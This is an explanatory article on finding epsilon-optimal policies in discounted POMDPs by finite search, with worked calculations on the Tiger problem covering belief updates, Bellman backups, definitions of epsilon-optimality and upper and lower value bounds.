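# Finite search for epsilon-optimal policies in discounted POMDPs, and what the error bound certifies

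## What is a discounted POMDP, and what does a search of one look like?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must make a series of decisions without seeing the state of the world. Each action brings a reward or penalty and may change the hidden state. The agent then receives an observation, often an unreliable one, that gives some information about the state. In a discounted POMDP, a reward counts for less the later it comes, so a search that looks only finitely many steps ahead can find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, where ε is a margin the planner chooses. The search can also provide a proof that the policy is within this margin.

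The model grew out of operations research and control theory. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Sondik with the first workable methods for computing solutions. A classic use is machine maintenance, where stopping a machine to inspect it costs money but running it without inspection risks a breakdown. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, lists later uses, including robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems and treatment planning in medicine.

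### The model

A finite POMDP has these parts:

- a finite set of states, written s;
- a finite set of actions, written a;
- a finite set of observations, written o;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o when action a has led to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), negative for costs;
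- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1;
- a starting belief b0, which gives the probability of each state before the agent has done anything.

In each step the agent picks an action and collects the reward, the state changes, and an observation arrives. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on without end. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value and one a hundred steps away for about 0.6 per cent. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that this expected value equals the expected undiscounted total when the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, which is 0.05 here.

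The planner knows all of these numbers. Monahan uses this assumption to separate POMDPs from problems in which the decision maker must also learn, for example, the transition probabilities. A POMDP agent knows exactly how unreliable its sensor is, even though it is unsure which state it is in.

The standard small example is the Tiger problem, which *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) adapted from an older puzzle. An agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues use, the reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening either door resets the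 problem: the tiger goes behind either door with equal probability, what the agent hears then carries no information, and play continues. The discount factor is 0.95, and the starting belief is one half for each door.

### From the history to a belief

An agent that cannot see the state can do badly if it reacts only to its latest observation, as an example that Spaan takes from Singh and colleagues shows. Two states look identical, and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. The action that gives 1 is different in each state. With γ = 0.95, an agent that could see the state would collect a total discounted reward of 20. A fixed rule from observation to action always repeats the same action, which yields −18 at best. Tossing a coin at every step averages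 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which yields at least 18 even if its first guess is wrong.

So the agent needs memory, but a full record of actions and observations grows without limit. The belief, written b, takes its place: a probability for each state, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s′ is

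b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in square brackets runs over every state s the agent might have been in, and gives the probability that the world is now in s′, before accounting for the observation. The factor O(s′, a, o) multiplies this by the probability of observing o when action a leads to s′. The divisor Pr(o | b, a) is the overall probability of observing o after taking action a in belief b. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

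Both steps are necessary, in that order. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the sum, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state. In the Tiger problem, the omission has no effect while the agent listens, because the tiger does not move. But after opening a door, the agent would remain as sure as before of the tiger's position, even though the tiger may have moved.

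The belief b keeps everything from the history that matters for choosing actions, because in a POMDP the past affects future states, observations and rewards only through the present state. For any plan that specifies what to do next and how to respond to each possible observation, the probability of each future is an average over the present states, weighted by b. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for every future under any given plan, so an agent that remembered the full history could do no better than one that remembered only the belief. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Kara and Yüksel, in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, treat the reduction from histories to beliefs as a standard result, and it holds well beyond the finite case.

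In the Tiger problem the belief boils down to a single count. Start from even odds. A growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 / 0.15, about 5.67, and a growl from the right divides them by the same number. A left growl and a right growl cancel, and their order is irrelevant. Let k be the net number of times the agent has heard the tiger on one side since a door was last opened. The probability that the tiger is on that side is

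0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k)

*QANTIS* (2026), a study of belief updates on quantum hardware, relies on the closed form to check the hardware's answers against exact ones. The first few values, with two quantities that follow from them, are:

| k | Probability that the tiger is on the side heard more often | Expected immediate reward for opening the opposite door | Probability that the next growl comes from the same side |
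|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 0.846 |

The table also shows why the agent needs to track more than the most likely state. The tiger is most likely on the same side at k = 1 and k = 2, but opening the opposite door loses 6.5 on average at k = 1 and gains 6.68 at k = 2. Under the policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for the discounted problem, the agent listens until one side leads by two growls and then opens the opposite door. When they cut the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required lead rose to five. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the general pattern as a threshold on the belief, which depends on the accuracy of listening and the length of the game.

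### Bellman's equation over beliefs

Treating beliefs as states turns the POMDP into an ordinary decision process in which the agent always knows the current state, because that state is its own belief. The expected immediate reward of action a in belief b is R(b, a), the average of R(s, a) over states s with weights b(s). If the model is correct, a belief computed from it gives the true probabilities of the states, so R(b, a) is the true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues make this point in response to the concern that the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in good states.

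The optimal value V*(b) is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from belief b. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from b, a and o. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the average optimal value of the possible next beliefs, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it. The optimal value of b is the value of the best action.

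Write V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on for the optimal values at k = 0, 1, 2 in the Tiger problem. The two sides mirror each other, so only the size of the lead matters. At the start the equation reads

V₀ = max { −1 + 0.95 V₁ , −45 + 0.95 V₀ }

with listening on the left and opening a door on the right. One growl later it reads

V₁ = max { −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀) , −6.5 + 0.95 V₀ }

(Opening the door the growl came from has an expected immediate reward of −83.5 and leads back to the same V₀, so it is never the best action.) V₀ depends on V₁, V₁ on V₂, and so on without end, so even this toy problem has infinitely many unknowns, one for each possible lead.

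### The search tree

A search follows the endless chain only part of the way. It builds a tree with b0 at the root. From each belief it draws one branch per action, and from each action one branch per observation, ending in the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The search takes the maximum over actions, because the agent chooses them, and averages over all observations, because they occur by chance. In *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008) call the unexpanded beliefs at the edge of the tree the fringe. The search estimates the value of each fringe belief, then works back towards the root, applying Bellman's equation at each belief on the way. Recomputing a belief's value from those of its successors is called a backup.

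Here is the calculation for the Tiger problem when only the next three rewards count and everything later counts as zero. Start with the last action. At k = 0 or k = 1 the best the agent can do is listen, for −1. At k = 2 it should open a door, for an expected 6.678. Now go back one step, to k = 1 with two actions left. Listening gives

−1 + 0.95 × (0.745 × 6.678 + 0.255 × (−1)) = 3.48

while opening a door and then listening gives −7.45. Back at the root, listening is worth −1 + 0.95 × 3.48, or about 2.31, and opening a door is far worse. With only two rewards in view, the best plan is to listen twice, for a value of −1.95, because a lead of one growl does not justify opening a door and the agent never gets to use a lead of two. The third step is what makes listening pay. If the search replaces the zeros at the fringe with numbers known to lie below or above the true values, the same backups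 produce lower or upper bounds on V*(b0).

Each belief in the Tiger tree has six branches below it, one for each pair of an action and an observation, so there are 36 beliefs two actions down. Only five distinct beliefs occur at that depth, from k = −2 to k = 2, where a lead on the left is positive and a lead on the right is negative. Ross and colleagues observe that most search algorithms store a repeated belief again each time it occurs, which keeps the structure a simple tree. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) notes that planners that expand every branch with exact beliefs are practical only when there are few states and observations.

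### One starting belief or all of them

A tree grown from b0 contains only beliefs the agent could reach. From any belief, each action leads to at most one new belief per observation, so a tree of finite depth is finite, although the set of all possible beliefs is a continuum. According to the textbook chapter *Online Belief State Planning*, the main attraction of planning from the current belief is that the reachable part of the belief space is usually small compared with the whole.

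The other approach is to solve for every belief at once. For a fixed number of remaining steps, there are finitely many conditional plans, and each plan's expected reward is a linear function of the belief. The optimal value is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Exact methods such as the one Kaelbling and colleagues present store these functions, usually as lists of numbers called alpha vectors, and discard those that are not the best at any belief.

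Solving for every belief takes more work than searching from one, but it gives a policy for any starting point. In the Tiger problem, an agent that starts at even odds will never be exactly 60 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, since no value of k gives that number. A search from even odds therefore never visits that belief, while a method that solves for every belief still has to work out what to do there. That work is useful if the agent gets a tip before the game and starts at 0.6. One growl from the left then takes it to about 0.895 instead of 0.85, and until it opens a door it reaches none of the beliefs in the original tree.

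Definitions differ on whether b0 is part of the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues do not list it among the model's parts. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) includes it, and describes the usual aim of discounted planning as finding a policy whose value from b0 is within ε of the maximum. If a search meets this aim for the agent that starts at even odds, the guarantee does not extend to the agent that starts at 0.6.

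## What does it mean for a policy to be within ε of optimal?

The loss of a policy at a belief b is the optimal value V*(b) minus the expected discounted reward of following the policy from b. Loss is never negative, because no policy can obtain more than V*(b). A policy is ε-optimal from b if its loss there is at most ε. Some papers call the loss "regret", and papers differ in what they mean by "ε-optimal". The Tiger problem is small enough to show these differences numerically.

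### Tiger policies and their losses

Take the policy of listening until one side leads by two growls and then opening the opposite door. Let V₀, V₁ and V₂ now stand for the values of this policy at even odds, at a lead of one and at a lead of two. The policy fixes the action at each belief, so the maximum in Bellman's equation disappears and three linear equations remain:

V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

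V₂ = 6.678 + 0.95 V₀

Substituting the last equation into the middle one gives V₁ = 3.726 + 0.9146 V₀. The top equation then becomes V₀ = 2.540 + 0.8689 V₀, so V₀ = 19.37, V₁ = 21.44 and V₂ = 25.08. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 1998) gives the general method for evaluating a finite-state controller, a policy that runs on a finite set of memory states. The method needs one linear equation for each pair of a memory state and a hidden state, which would make ten here. The symmetry between the doors reduces these to five, and averaging over the hidden state at each lead, weighted by the belief, leaves the three above.

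The same calculation for other leads gives this table:

| Policy | Value from even odds | Loss from even odds | Chance that an opened door hides the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of one | −73.59 | 92.96 | 15% |
| Open at a lead of two | 19.37 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Open at a lead of three | 16.26 | 3.11 | 0.55% |
| Open at a lead of four | 8.64 | 10.73 | 0.10% |
| Always listen | −20 | 39.37 | never opens a door |

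The losses are correct only if 19.37 is the optimal value. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, show that the optimal value is the one solution of Bellman's equation. It is therefore enough to check that no other action does better at any lead, given the values just found:

- At even odds, listening is worth 19.37 and opening a door −26.60.
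- At a lead of one, listening is worth 21.44 and opening the better door 11.90.
- At a lead of two, opening is worth 25.08 and listening again 24.38.
- At a lead of three or more, opening is worth at least 27.80. No lead is worth more than 10 + 0.95 × 19.37 = 28.40, so listening is worth at most −1 + 0.95 × 28.40 = 25.98.

Opening at a lead of two is therefore exactly optimal. Opening at a lead of three is 4-optimal from even odds and not 3-optimal.

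These values include rewards over an infinite horizon. Chattopadhayay and Halder use the same rewards, accuracy and discount factor but stop after 20 steps. Later rewards account for about 36 per cent of the total discounted weight, so scores from their version are not comparable with 19.37.

### From one belief or from every belief

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) presents a search that starts from belief b0 and returns a policy whose loss at b0 is at most ε. A footnote adds that the agent can follow this policy from any other belief, but the loss there is limited only by the gap between the upper and lower bounds at that belief, which may exceed ε. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Zhang, 2001) sets a stricter standard, calling a policy ε-optimal only if its loss is at most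 ε at every belief. Hansen has an algorithm for each standard. One improves a controller for all beliefs, and the other searches forward from a starting belief.

A policy can meet one of the two standards and fall far short of the other. Suppose a Tiger policy follows the optimal rule at every belief that can occur from even odds, and listens at all others. Its loss from even odds is zero. An agent that starts 60 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left never reaches a belief at which this policy opens a door, so it listens for ever, for a value of −20. If it had instead followed the optimal rule as though it had started from even odds, its expected value would have been 19.37 wherever the tiger was. The policy's loss from 0.6 is therefore at least 39.37.

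Loss can also grow at beliefs the agent does reach. The policy that opens at a lead of three loses 3.11 from even odds but 3.56 from a lead of two, where it listens again instead of opening. With ε = 3.2, it is therefore within ε of optimal at the start but not after two growls from the same side.

Covering every belief can also take a larger policy. In a small maze problem called the cheese grid, Hansen reports that an optimal controller for a uniform starting belief has five memory states, while the controller that is optimal from every starting belief has fourteen.

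Definitions also differ in which policies they compare a policy with. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) compares a policy with the best of its own type, for instance the best fixed rule that maps the latest observation to an action. In the earlier example of two states that look identical, the best such rule earns −18, so it is optimal by that comparison. An agent that remembers its last action earns at least 18, so the rule's loss against V* is at least 36.

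### Policies, single actions and estimates

Many searches plan only the next action and then search again after each observation. *Theoretical Analysis of Heuristic Search Methods for Online POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and Chaib-draa, 2007) defines Q*(b, a) as the value of taking action a once in belief b and acting optimally afterward. An action is ε-optimal if V*(b) − Q*(b, a) is at most ε. At a lead of two in the Tiger problem, listening once more loses 25.08 − 24.38 = 0.70 in value, so listening is 1-optimal. The policy that opens at a lead of three listens every time it reaches a lead of two, and from even odds these repeated losses add up to 3.11.

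The literature does not always distinguish an ε-optimal policy from an ε-optimal action. The 2007 paper describes its search as converging to an ε-optimal policy, although the algorithm returns one action. In their later survey, Ross and colleagues state that the search guarantees an ε-optimal action for the current belief.

A good estimate of the optimal value is less useful than a near-optimal policy. As Lusena and colleagues point out, anyone who can find and evaluate a near-optimal policy also has a number close to the optimal value. An estimate of 19.4 for the Tiger problem is off by less than 0.03, but it is not enough to decide whether to listen or open a door.

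If the planner has a value estimate for every belief, the agent can look one step ahead and take the action that appears best. Sawaki and Ichikawa prove that when the estimates are everywhere within δ of V*, this policy loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 38δ at γ = 0.95. Estimates within 0.1 of V* therefore guarantee only that the loss is at most 3.8.

A poor value estimate can still produce an optimal policy, because choosing an action depends only on how the actions compare. With a discount factor of 0.95, adding 1,000 to V* at every belief raises the apparent value of every action by 950 and leaves the choice unchanged. In an example from Ross and colleagues, one action is worth at most 11.5 and another at least 13.7, so the search can drop the first while both values are still uncertain. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) uses this to stop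 early. Once the bounds on the actions at the root no longer overlap, the search has identified the optimal action, however wide the bounds still are.

The meaning of ε varies between papers, so it needs checking. Value iteration repeats the backup over all beliefs until the value estimates settle. Zhang and Zhang stop it when the largest change between two rounds falls below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), which guarantees that the resulting policy loses at most ε. The version that Kaelbling and colleagues print stops when the change itself falls below ε, which guarantees a loss of at most 38ε at γ = 0.95.

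### The units of ε

The margin ε is an amount of discounted reward, in the same units as the rewards. If every reward in the Tiger problem is multiplied by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, the optimal value becomes 1,937, and the policy that opens at a lead of three falls 311 short of it. A policy that was 4-optimal is now 400-optimal, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

Suppose an algorithm finds a policy with a loss of at most 1 on every problem. If we multiply a problem's rewards by 100 and run the algorithm, the policy it returns has a loss of at most 0.01 under the original rewards. Lusena and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that, when no reward is negative, a fast algorithm with one fixed additive margin exists if and only if a fast algorithm exists for every percentage margin.

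Rescaling the rewards does not change a loss expressed as a percentage of the optimal value, but adding the same amount to every reward does. In the original problem, opening at a lead of three loses 16 per cent of the optimal value. Subtracting 0.97 from every reward lowers every policy's value by 0.97/0.05 = 19.4, so the differences between policies stay the same. The optimal value is now about −0.03, and the loss of 3.11 is more than a hundred times its size. Lusena and colleagues restrict their main results on relative error to non-negative rewards for a related reason. If the best policy has a positive value, a policy worth zero or less can never be within 50 per cent of it, so finding a policy with even a loose percentage guarantee would determine whether any policy has a positive value.

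Some benchmarks nonetheless use a relative standard. *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-based POMDP Planning* (2014) reports runs that ended after 1,000 seconds or once the gap was below one unit in the third significant digit. That threshold is 0.1 for a value near 19.4 and 10 for a value near 1,940.

A policy's loss can also be compared with the value range W = (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. No two policies can differ in value by more than W. W scales with the rewards, and adding a constant fee to every step does not change it. In the Tiger problem, W is 110/0.05 = 2,200. Almost any policy looks good by this measure. Even always listening, which never wins a prize, falls short of the optimal value by only 1.8 per cent of W. An additive ε is easier to interpret if whoever sets it first decides how large a loss would matter in the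 problem at hand.

### Why allow any loss at all?

Every finite discounted POMDP has a policy that attains the optimal value from every belief, a standard result that Sawaki and Ichikawa cite. This optimal policy is also ε-optimal for every positive ε, so ε-optimal policies always exist.

An optimal policy can be difficult to write down. The optimal Tiger policy from even odds needs five memory states, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right. With the lower hearing accuracy of 0.65, it opens a door at a lead of five and needs eleven states. For some POMDPs, no finite number is enough. Kaelbling and colleagues note that even with two hidden states, optimal behaviour can require the agent to keep a count that has no upper limit. On such a problem, Hansen's method may keep improving a controller without ever reaching an optimal one.

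Any positive ε removes this obstacle. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps and then repeats one action forever. Only finitely many histories can occur in those steps, so a finite memory can store the whole plan. Discounting makes the loss from repeating one action arbitrarily small if the switch comes late enough.

A policy within ε of optimal may still need more memory than a device has. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) defines, for each number of bits B, the smallest loss that any policy with at most 2^B memory states can achieve. If that loss is positive, better planning cannot remove it without more memory. In the Tiger problem with the usual listening accuracy, the smallest loss is zero at B = 3, because eight memory states are enough for an optimal policy.

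### An average over outcomes

Loss compares expected values, and the result of a single run can be far from the expected value. Under the optimal Tiger policy, the agent opens a door when it is 97 per cent sure that the prize is behind it, so it meets the tiger in about 3 per cent of openings. If the agent hears the first two growls from the same side, the first three discounted rewards total 7.1 when the prize is behind the opened door and −92.2 when the tiger is, and neither total is evidence against the policy's optimality.

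By the same standard, a policy that meets the tiger less often can be worse. Opening at a lead of three reduces the rate to about one in 183 openings, but the agent then listens 4.2 times per opening on average instead of 2.7, and the added listening penalties and delay outweigh the lower risk. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were above about 123 instead of 100, opening at a lead of three would be better than opening at a lead of two.

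Someone who thinks one tiger in 33 openings is too many can therefore raise the penalty or change the objective. For the second option, Kaelbling and colleagues point to work by Koenig and Simmons, which shows how planners built to maximise expected total reward can also optimise risk-sensitive behaviour. With the original rewards and objective, though, the policy that meets the tiger in 3 per cent of its openings has a loss of exactly zero.

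## Why does searching to a finite depth bound the optimal value?

A policy's value is a sum over infinitely many steps, so no search can examine them all. A search does not need to, because discounting limits how much the steps beyond a given depth can add or subtract in total, and the same limit holds for every policy.

### Cutting off the later rewards

Let F be the largest expected discounted total of the first D rewards that any policy can obtain from b0. A search to depth D that counts all later rewards as zero computes F exactly. For the Tiger problem with D = 3, this search gave 2.31. The rewards after step D all carry an extra factor of γ^D, and each lies between R_min and R_max, so together they contribute at least γ^D R_min/(1 − γ) and at most γ^D R_max/(1 − γ).

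No policy can beat F over the first D steps, or collect more than the largest reward at every step after that. So

V*(b0) ≤ F + γ^D R_max/(1 − γ)

Now take a policy that follows the best D-step plan and then does anything at all. Its value is at least

F + γ^D R_min/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F. The policy's loss from b0 is at most γ^D (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), which is γ^D W, where W is the value range. To bring this down to ε, the search needs γ^D W ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives the depth:

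D ≥ ln(W/ε) / ln(1/γ), rounded up to a whole number

In the Tiger problem W = 2,200 and ln(1/0.95) = 0.0513. For ε = 1 the formula gives 7.696/0.0513 = 150.04, so the search needs depth 151. (Depth 150 just misses, because 0.95^150 × 2,200 is 1.002.)

The margin has little effect on the depth: each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 45 steps. The discount factor matters much more, because it changes both W and the rate at which later rewards fade. With the same Tiger rewards and ε = 1, the depth is 67 at γ = 0.9 and 926 at γ = 0.99. The numbers of states, actions and observations do not appear in the formula, though they determine how many beliefs a tree of that depth contains.

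### Better numbers at the fringe

For D = 3, the bounds so far on the optimal value of the Tiger problem are −1,712 and 173.8. The lower bound is very pessimistic because it is calculated as if the agent meets the tiger at every step from the fourth onwards. An agent that only listens gets −20, so using −20 at the fringe instead of −2,000 is just as valid and gives a much tighter bound.

In general, the search can use any lower bound L and upper bound U at the fringe, and back both up to the root. Ross and colleagues give the equations, which are Bellman's equation with a bound in place of V*:

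L(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) L(b′), and L(b) = maxₐ L(b, a)

U(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) U(b′), and U(b) = maxₐ U(b, a)

The results are still bounds because a backup preserves order, meaning that raising the value of a successor can never lower the value of the belief above it. L(b) would still be valid with any single action in place of the maximum, since the agent is free to take that action. For U(b), the maximum must include every action except those proven not to be the best.

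The gap shrinks on the way up, and it takes three steps to see by how much.

1. For a single action, the immediate reward is the same in both equations and cancels. Smith and Simmons use the resulting identity: the gap of an action is γ times the average gap of its successors, weighted by the probabilities of the observations. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the action's gap is at most γ times the largest gap among its successors.
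2. For a belief, let a be the action with the highest upper bound. Then U(b) = U(b, a), while L(b) is at least L(b, a). The gap at b is therefore no larger than the gap of a.
3. Each level of the tree contributes one factor of γ. After a full search to depth D, the gap at b0 is at most γ^D times the largest gap at the fringe.

The truncation argument is the special case in which every fringe belief has a gap of W. With tighter bounds, the largest fringe gap replaces W in the depth formula. Smith and Simmons give the sufficient depth for their search in this form. If every fringe belief of the Tiger tree has L = −20 and U = 200, the largest gap is 220, and a depth of 106 is enough for ε = 1, instead of 151.

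One expansion of the even belief shows the first factor of 0.95. Listening is worth at least −1 + 0.95 × (−20) = −20 and at most −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189. Opening a door is worth at least −45 − 19 = −64 and at most −45 + 190 = 145. The new bounds at the root are the larger of the two lower figures and the larger of the two upper ones, −20 and 189, so the gap has fallen from 220 to 209. Continuing to expand every belief, level by level, gives:

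| Depth of the full search | Lower bound at even odds | Upper bound at even odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 200 | 220 |
| 1 | −20 | 189 | 209 |
| 2 | −20 | 178.55 | 198.55 |
| 3 | −14.84 | 173.78 | 188.62 |
| 106 | about 19.2 | about 20.1 | 0.96 |

The lower bound does not move until the third level, the first at which listening pays.

In this table the gap is exactly 220 × 0.95^D, the largest the argument allows, because both fringe bounds are constants. Adding the same number to the value of every fringe belief does not change which actions the search selects, so both backups yield the same plan and differ only in the discounted constant at the end. A full search with these bounds therefore has to reach depth 106. Finishing earlier requires fringe bounds that are closer together.

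The same reasoning applies to an estimate that is not itself a bound but is within δ of V* at every belief. Subtracting δ from the estimate gives a lower bound on V*, and adding δ gives an upper bound, so a D-step search that uses the estimate at its fringe returns a value within γ^D δ of V*. Ross and colleagues present this as a way to improve a rough solution computed in advance. When γ = 0.95, each level of search removes 5 per cent of the remaining worst-case error.

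Sawaki and Ichikawa show how to use the change in the first round to calculate how many rounds are needed when each round backs up every belief. If the first round changes the value by at most c at every belief, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ c/(1 − γ). In the Tiger problem, starting from zero everywhere, the first round produces the best immediate reward at each belief, which lies between −1 and 10. Hence c = 10, and 104 rounds reduce the error to at most 1. Bounding decreases and increases separately also gives bounds on V*. The first round lowers no value by more than 1, so all rounds together lower it by at most 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 20. Similarly, the first round raises no value by more than 10, so all rounds together raise it by at most 200. V* therefore lies between −20 and 200, the same bounds as above.

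### Lower bounds from policies the agent could follow

The value of any policy is a lower bound on V*. The question is which policies are both good and easy to evaluate.

The simplest lower bounds come from repeating one action forever. For each action, Smith and Simmons assume that the agent is always in the worst state for that action, which gives min R(s, a)/(1 − γ), and then take the largest value. In the Tiger problem, these values are −20 for listening and −2,000 for opening either door. Ross and colleagues describe a more careful version, the blind policy, which tracks how the state probabilities change as the action repeats. Opening the left door forever from even odds is then worth −45/0.05 = −900. If the agent knows that the prize is behind the left door at the start, the value is still only 10 − 0.95 × 900 = −845. Always listening therefore remains the best of the three repeated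 actions at every belief. Ross and colleagues call these bounds quick to compute but usually not very tight.

An agent that ignores its observations can still vary its actions, and the value of its best plan is also a lower bound on the optimal value. Varying actions doesn't help in the Tiger problem, because without the growls, opening a door always has an expected reward of −45, so the best plan is again to listen forever. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that this bound is rarely useful over an infinite horizon, because finding the best plan without observations is undecidable.

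Finite-state controllers are more promising because they respond to observations and are still easy to evaluate. From a fixed memory state, a controller's value is a linear function of the belief, so at a fringe belief the search can evaluate every memory state as a starting point and keep the highest value. The Tiger controller that opens a door at a lead of two already gives the optimal values, so the lower bound cannot rise further, although the search cannot confirm this until the upper bound comes down. The controller that waits for a lead of three would give 16.26 at even odds, which is far better than −20.

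Another advantage of bounds that come from policies is that a backup never lowers them, because the maximum over actions includes the action the policy would have taken. Sawaki and Ichikawa prove the corresponding result for costs, where a bound that starts at the cost of a fixed policy falls steadily to the optimum under repeated backups.

A valid lower bound from another source may lack this property. Suppose we know that the Tiger problem is worth at least 19 when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the planner uses −20 as the lower bound at all other beliefs. Expanding the root replaces 19 with the larger of −20 for listening and −45 + 0.95 × 19 = −26.95 for opening, so the bound drops to −20. The new bound is still valid, but it is looser. Keeping the larger of the old and new lower bounds, and the smaller of the old and new upper bounds, prevents this.

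### Upper bounds from extra information

An upper bound on V* must hold for every policy, so evaluating a single policy cannot establish one. The usual approach is to solve an easier problem in which the agent receives extra information. The agent can always ignore this information and act as before, so its optimal value in the easier problem is at least V*. The bound is tighter when the extra information increases the optimal value by less.

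The most optimistic assumption is that the agent observes the state at every step. Solving this fully observed problem gives a value for each state, and averaging those values with the belief b as weights gives U(b). In the Tiger problem, an agent that always knows where the tiger is collects 10 at every step, for a value of 200.

The QMDP bound assumes that the agent does not know the state when it chooses the current action but observes it from the next step on. If both states are equally likely, the agent's best plan under this assumption is to listen once, for a reward of −1, and then collect 10 at every later step, for a discounted total of 189. Expanding the root once produced the same value because QMDP applies a single backup to the fully observed values.

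The fast informed bound, which Hauskrecht introduces, delays the revelation by one more step. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, describe it as the value of an agent that sees each state one time step late. At the start and after each opened door, the Tiger agent has to listen once to learn where the tiger is, and then it can open the right door. Its rewards run −1, 10, −1, 10 and so on, so the value from even odds is

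(−1 + 0.95 × 10) / (1 − 0.95²) = 87.2

Krale and colleagues add a further step of delay. Under their tighter informed bound the Tiger agent listens twice before each certain prize, and the value falls to

(−1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 10) / (1 − 0.95³) = 49.6

Both results agree with the reported figures for this problem. The delay makes the bounds tighter because each prize now requires more listening, as it does in the real problem. The real agent also listens about twice, or a little more, on average before reaching a lead of two, but it still sometimes meets the tiger.

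Hauskrecht derives the same ordering algebraically. In an exact backup, the agent chooses how to continue after each observation, and the same choice applies to every state it might be in. The value is therefore a maximum of sums over states. The fast informed bound allows a separate choice for each possible current state, and QMDP allows one for each possible next state. The fully observed problem also lets the current action depend on the state. Each change moves a maximum inside another sum, and a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ignoring observations moves the maximum outside the sum over observations, so it gives a lower bound.

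Better bounds take more computation. According to Krale and colleagues, computing the tighter informed bound in advance takes up to |A| × |O| times as much computation as the fast informed bound, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. Looking up the value of a belief afterwards takes the same amount for both. One more step of delay would multiply the advance computation by a further |A|² × |O|².

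The gain also varies widely between problems. In a small version of RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, both bounds are 18.3, while the optimal value is about 16.9. All the uncertainty in RockSample lies in the initial state, so a longer delay barely lowers the agent's value. In a maintenance problem with two components, the solver SARSOP closed its gap in 106 seconds with the tighter bound, compared with 616 seconds with the fast informed bound. On a larger RockSample problem with more than 12,000 states, the tighter bound increased preparation time from 106 to 413 seconds, and SARSOP did better at first with the looser bound.

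### Upper bounds by interpolation

A search can also get an upper bound at a new belief from upper bounds at beliefs it has already examined, because the optimal value function V* is convex. Suppose a belief is a mixture of two others. An agent told which of the two the state was drawn from could do at least as well as one that wasn't told, so the optimal value of the mixture is at most the same mixture of the two optimal values.

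After one growl, the tiger is on one side with probability 0.85. This belief is a mixture of even odds, with weight 0.3, and certainty, with weight 0.7. The optimal value is 19.37 at even odds and 28.40 at certainty, so at this belief it is at most 0.3 × 19.37 + 0.7 × 28.40 = 25.69. The true value is 21.44.

*Computationally feasible bounds for partially observed Markov decision processes* (1991) builds upper and lower bounds on this kind of finite grid of beliefs. Evenly spaced grids grow quickly, and for a problem with 20 states, Hauskrecht lists successive sizes of 20, 210, 1,540 and 8,855 points. Hauskrecht therefore starts from the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state and simulates which beliefs follow from them to choose the other points. The method interpolates between those starting beliefs and one chosen point at a time, and keeps the lowest result. On a maze with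 20 states, 80 points chosen this way gave a better bound than an even grid of 210. Points chosen at random hardly improved the bound, because they fell in the middle of the belief space, where the calculation never used them.

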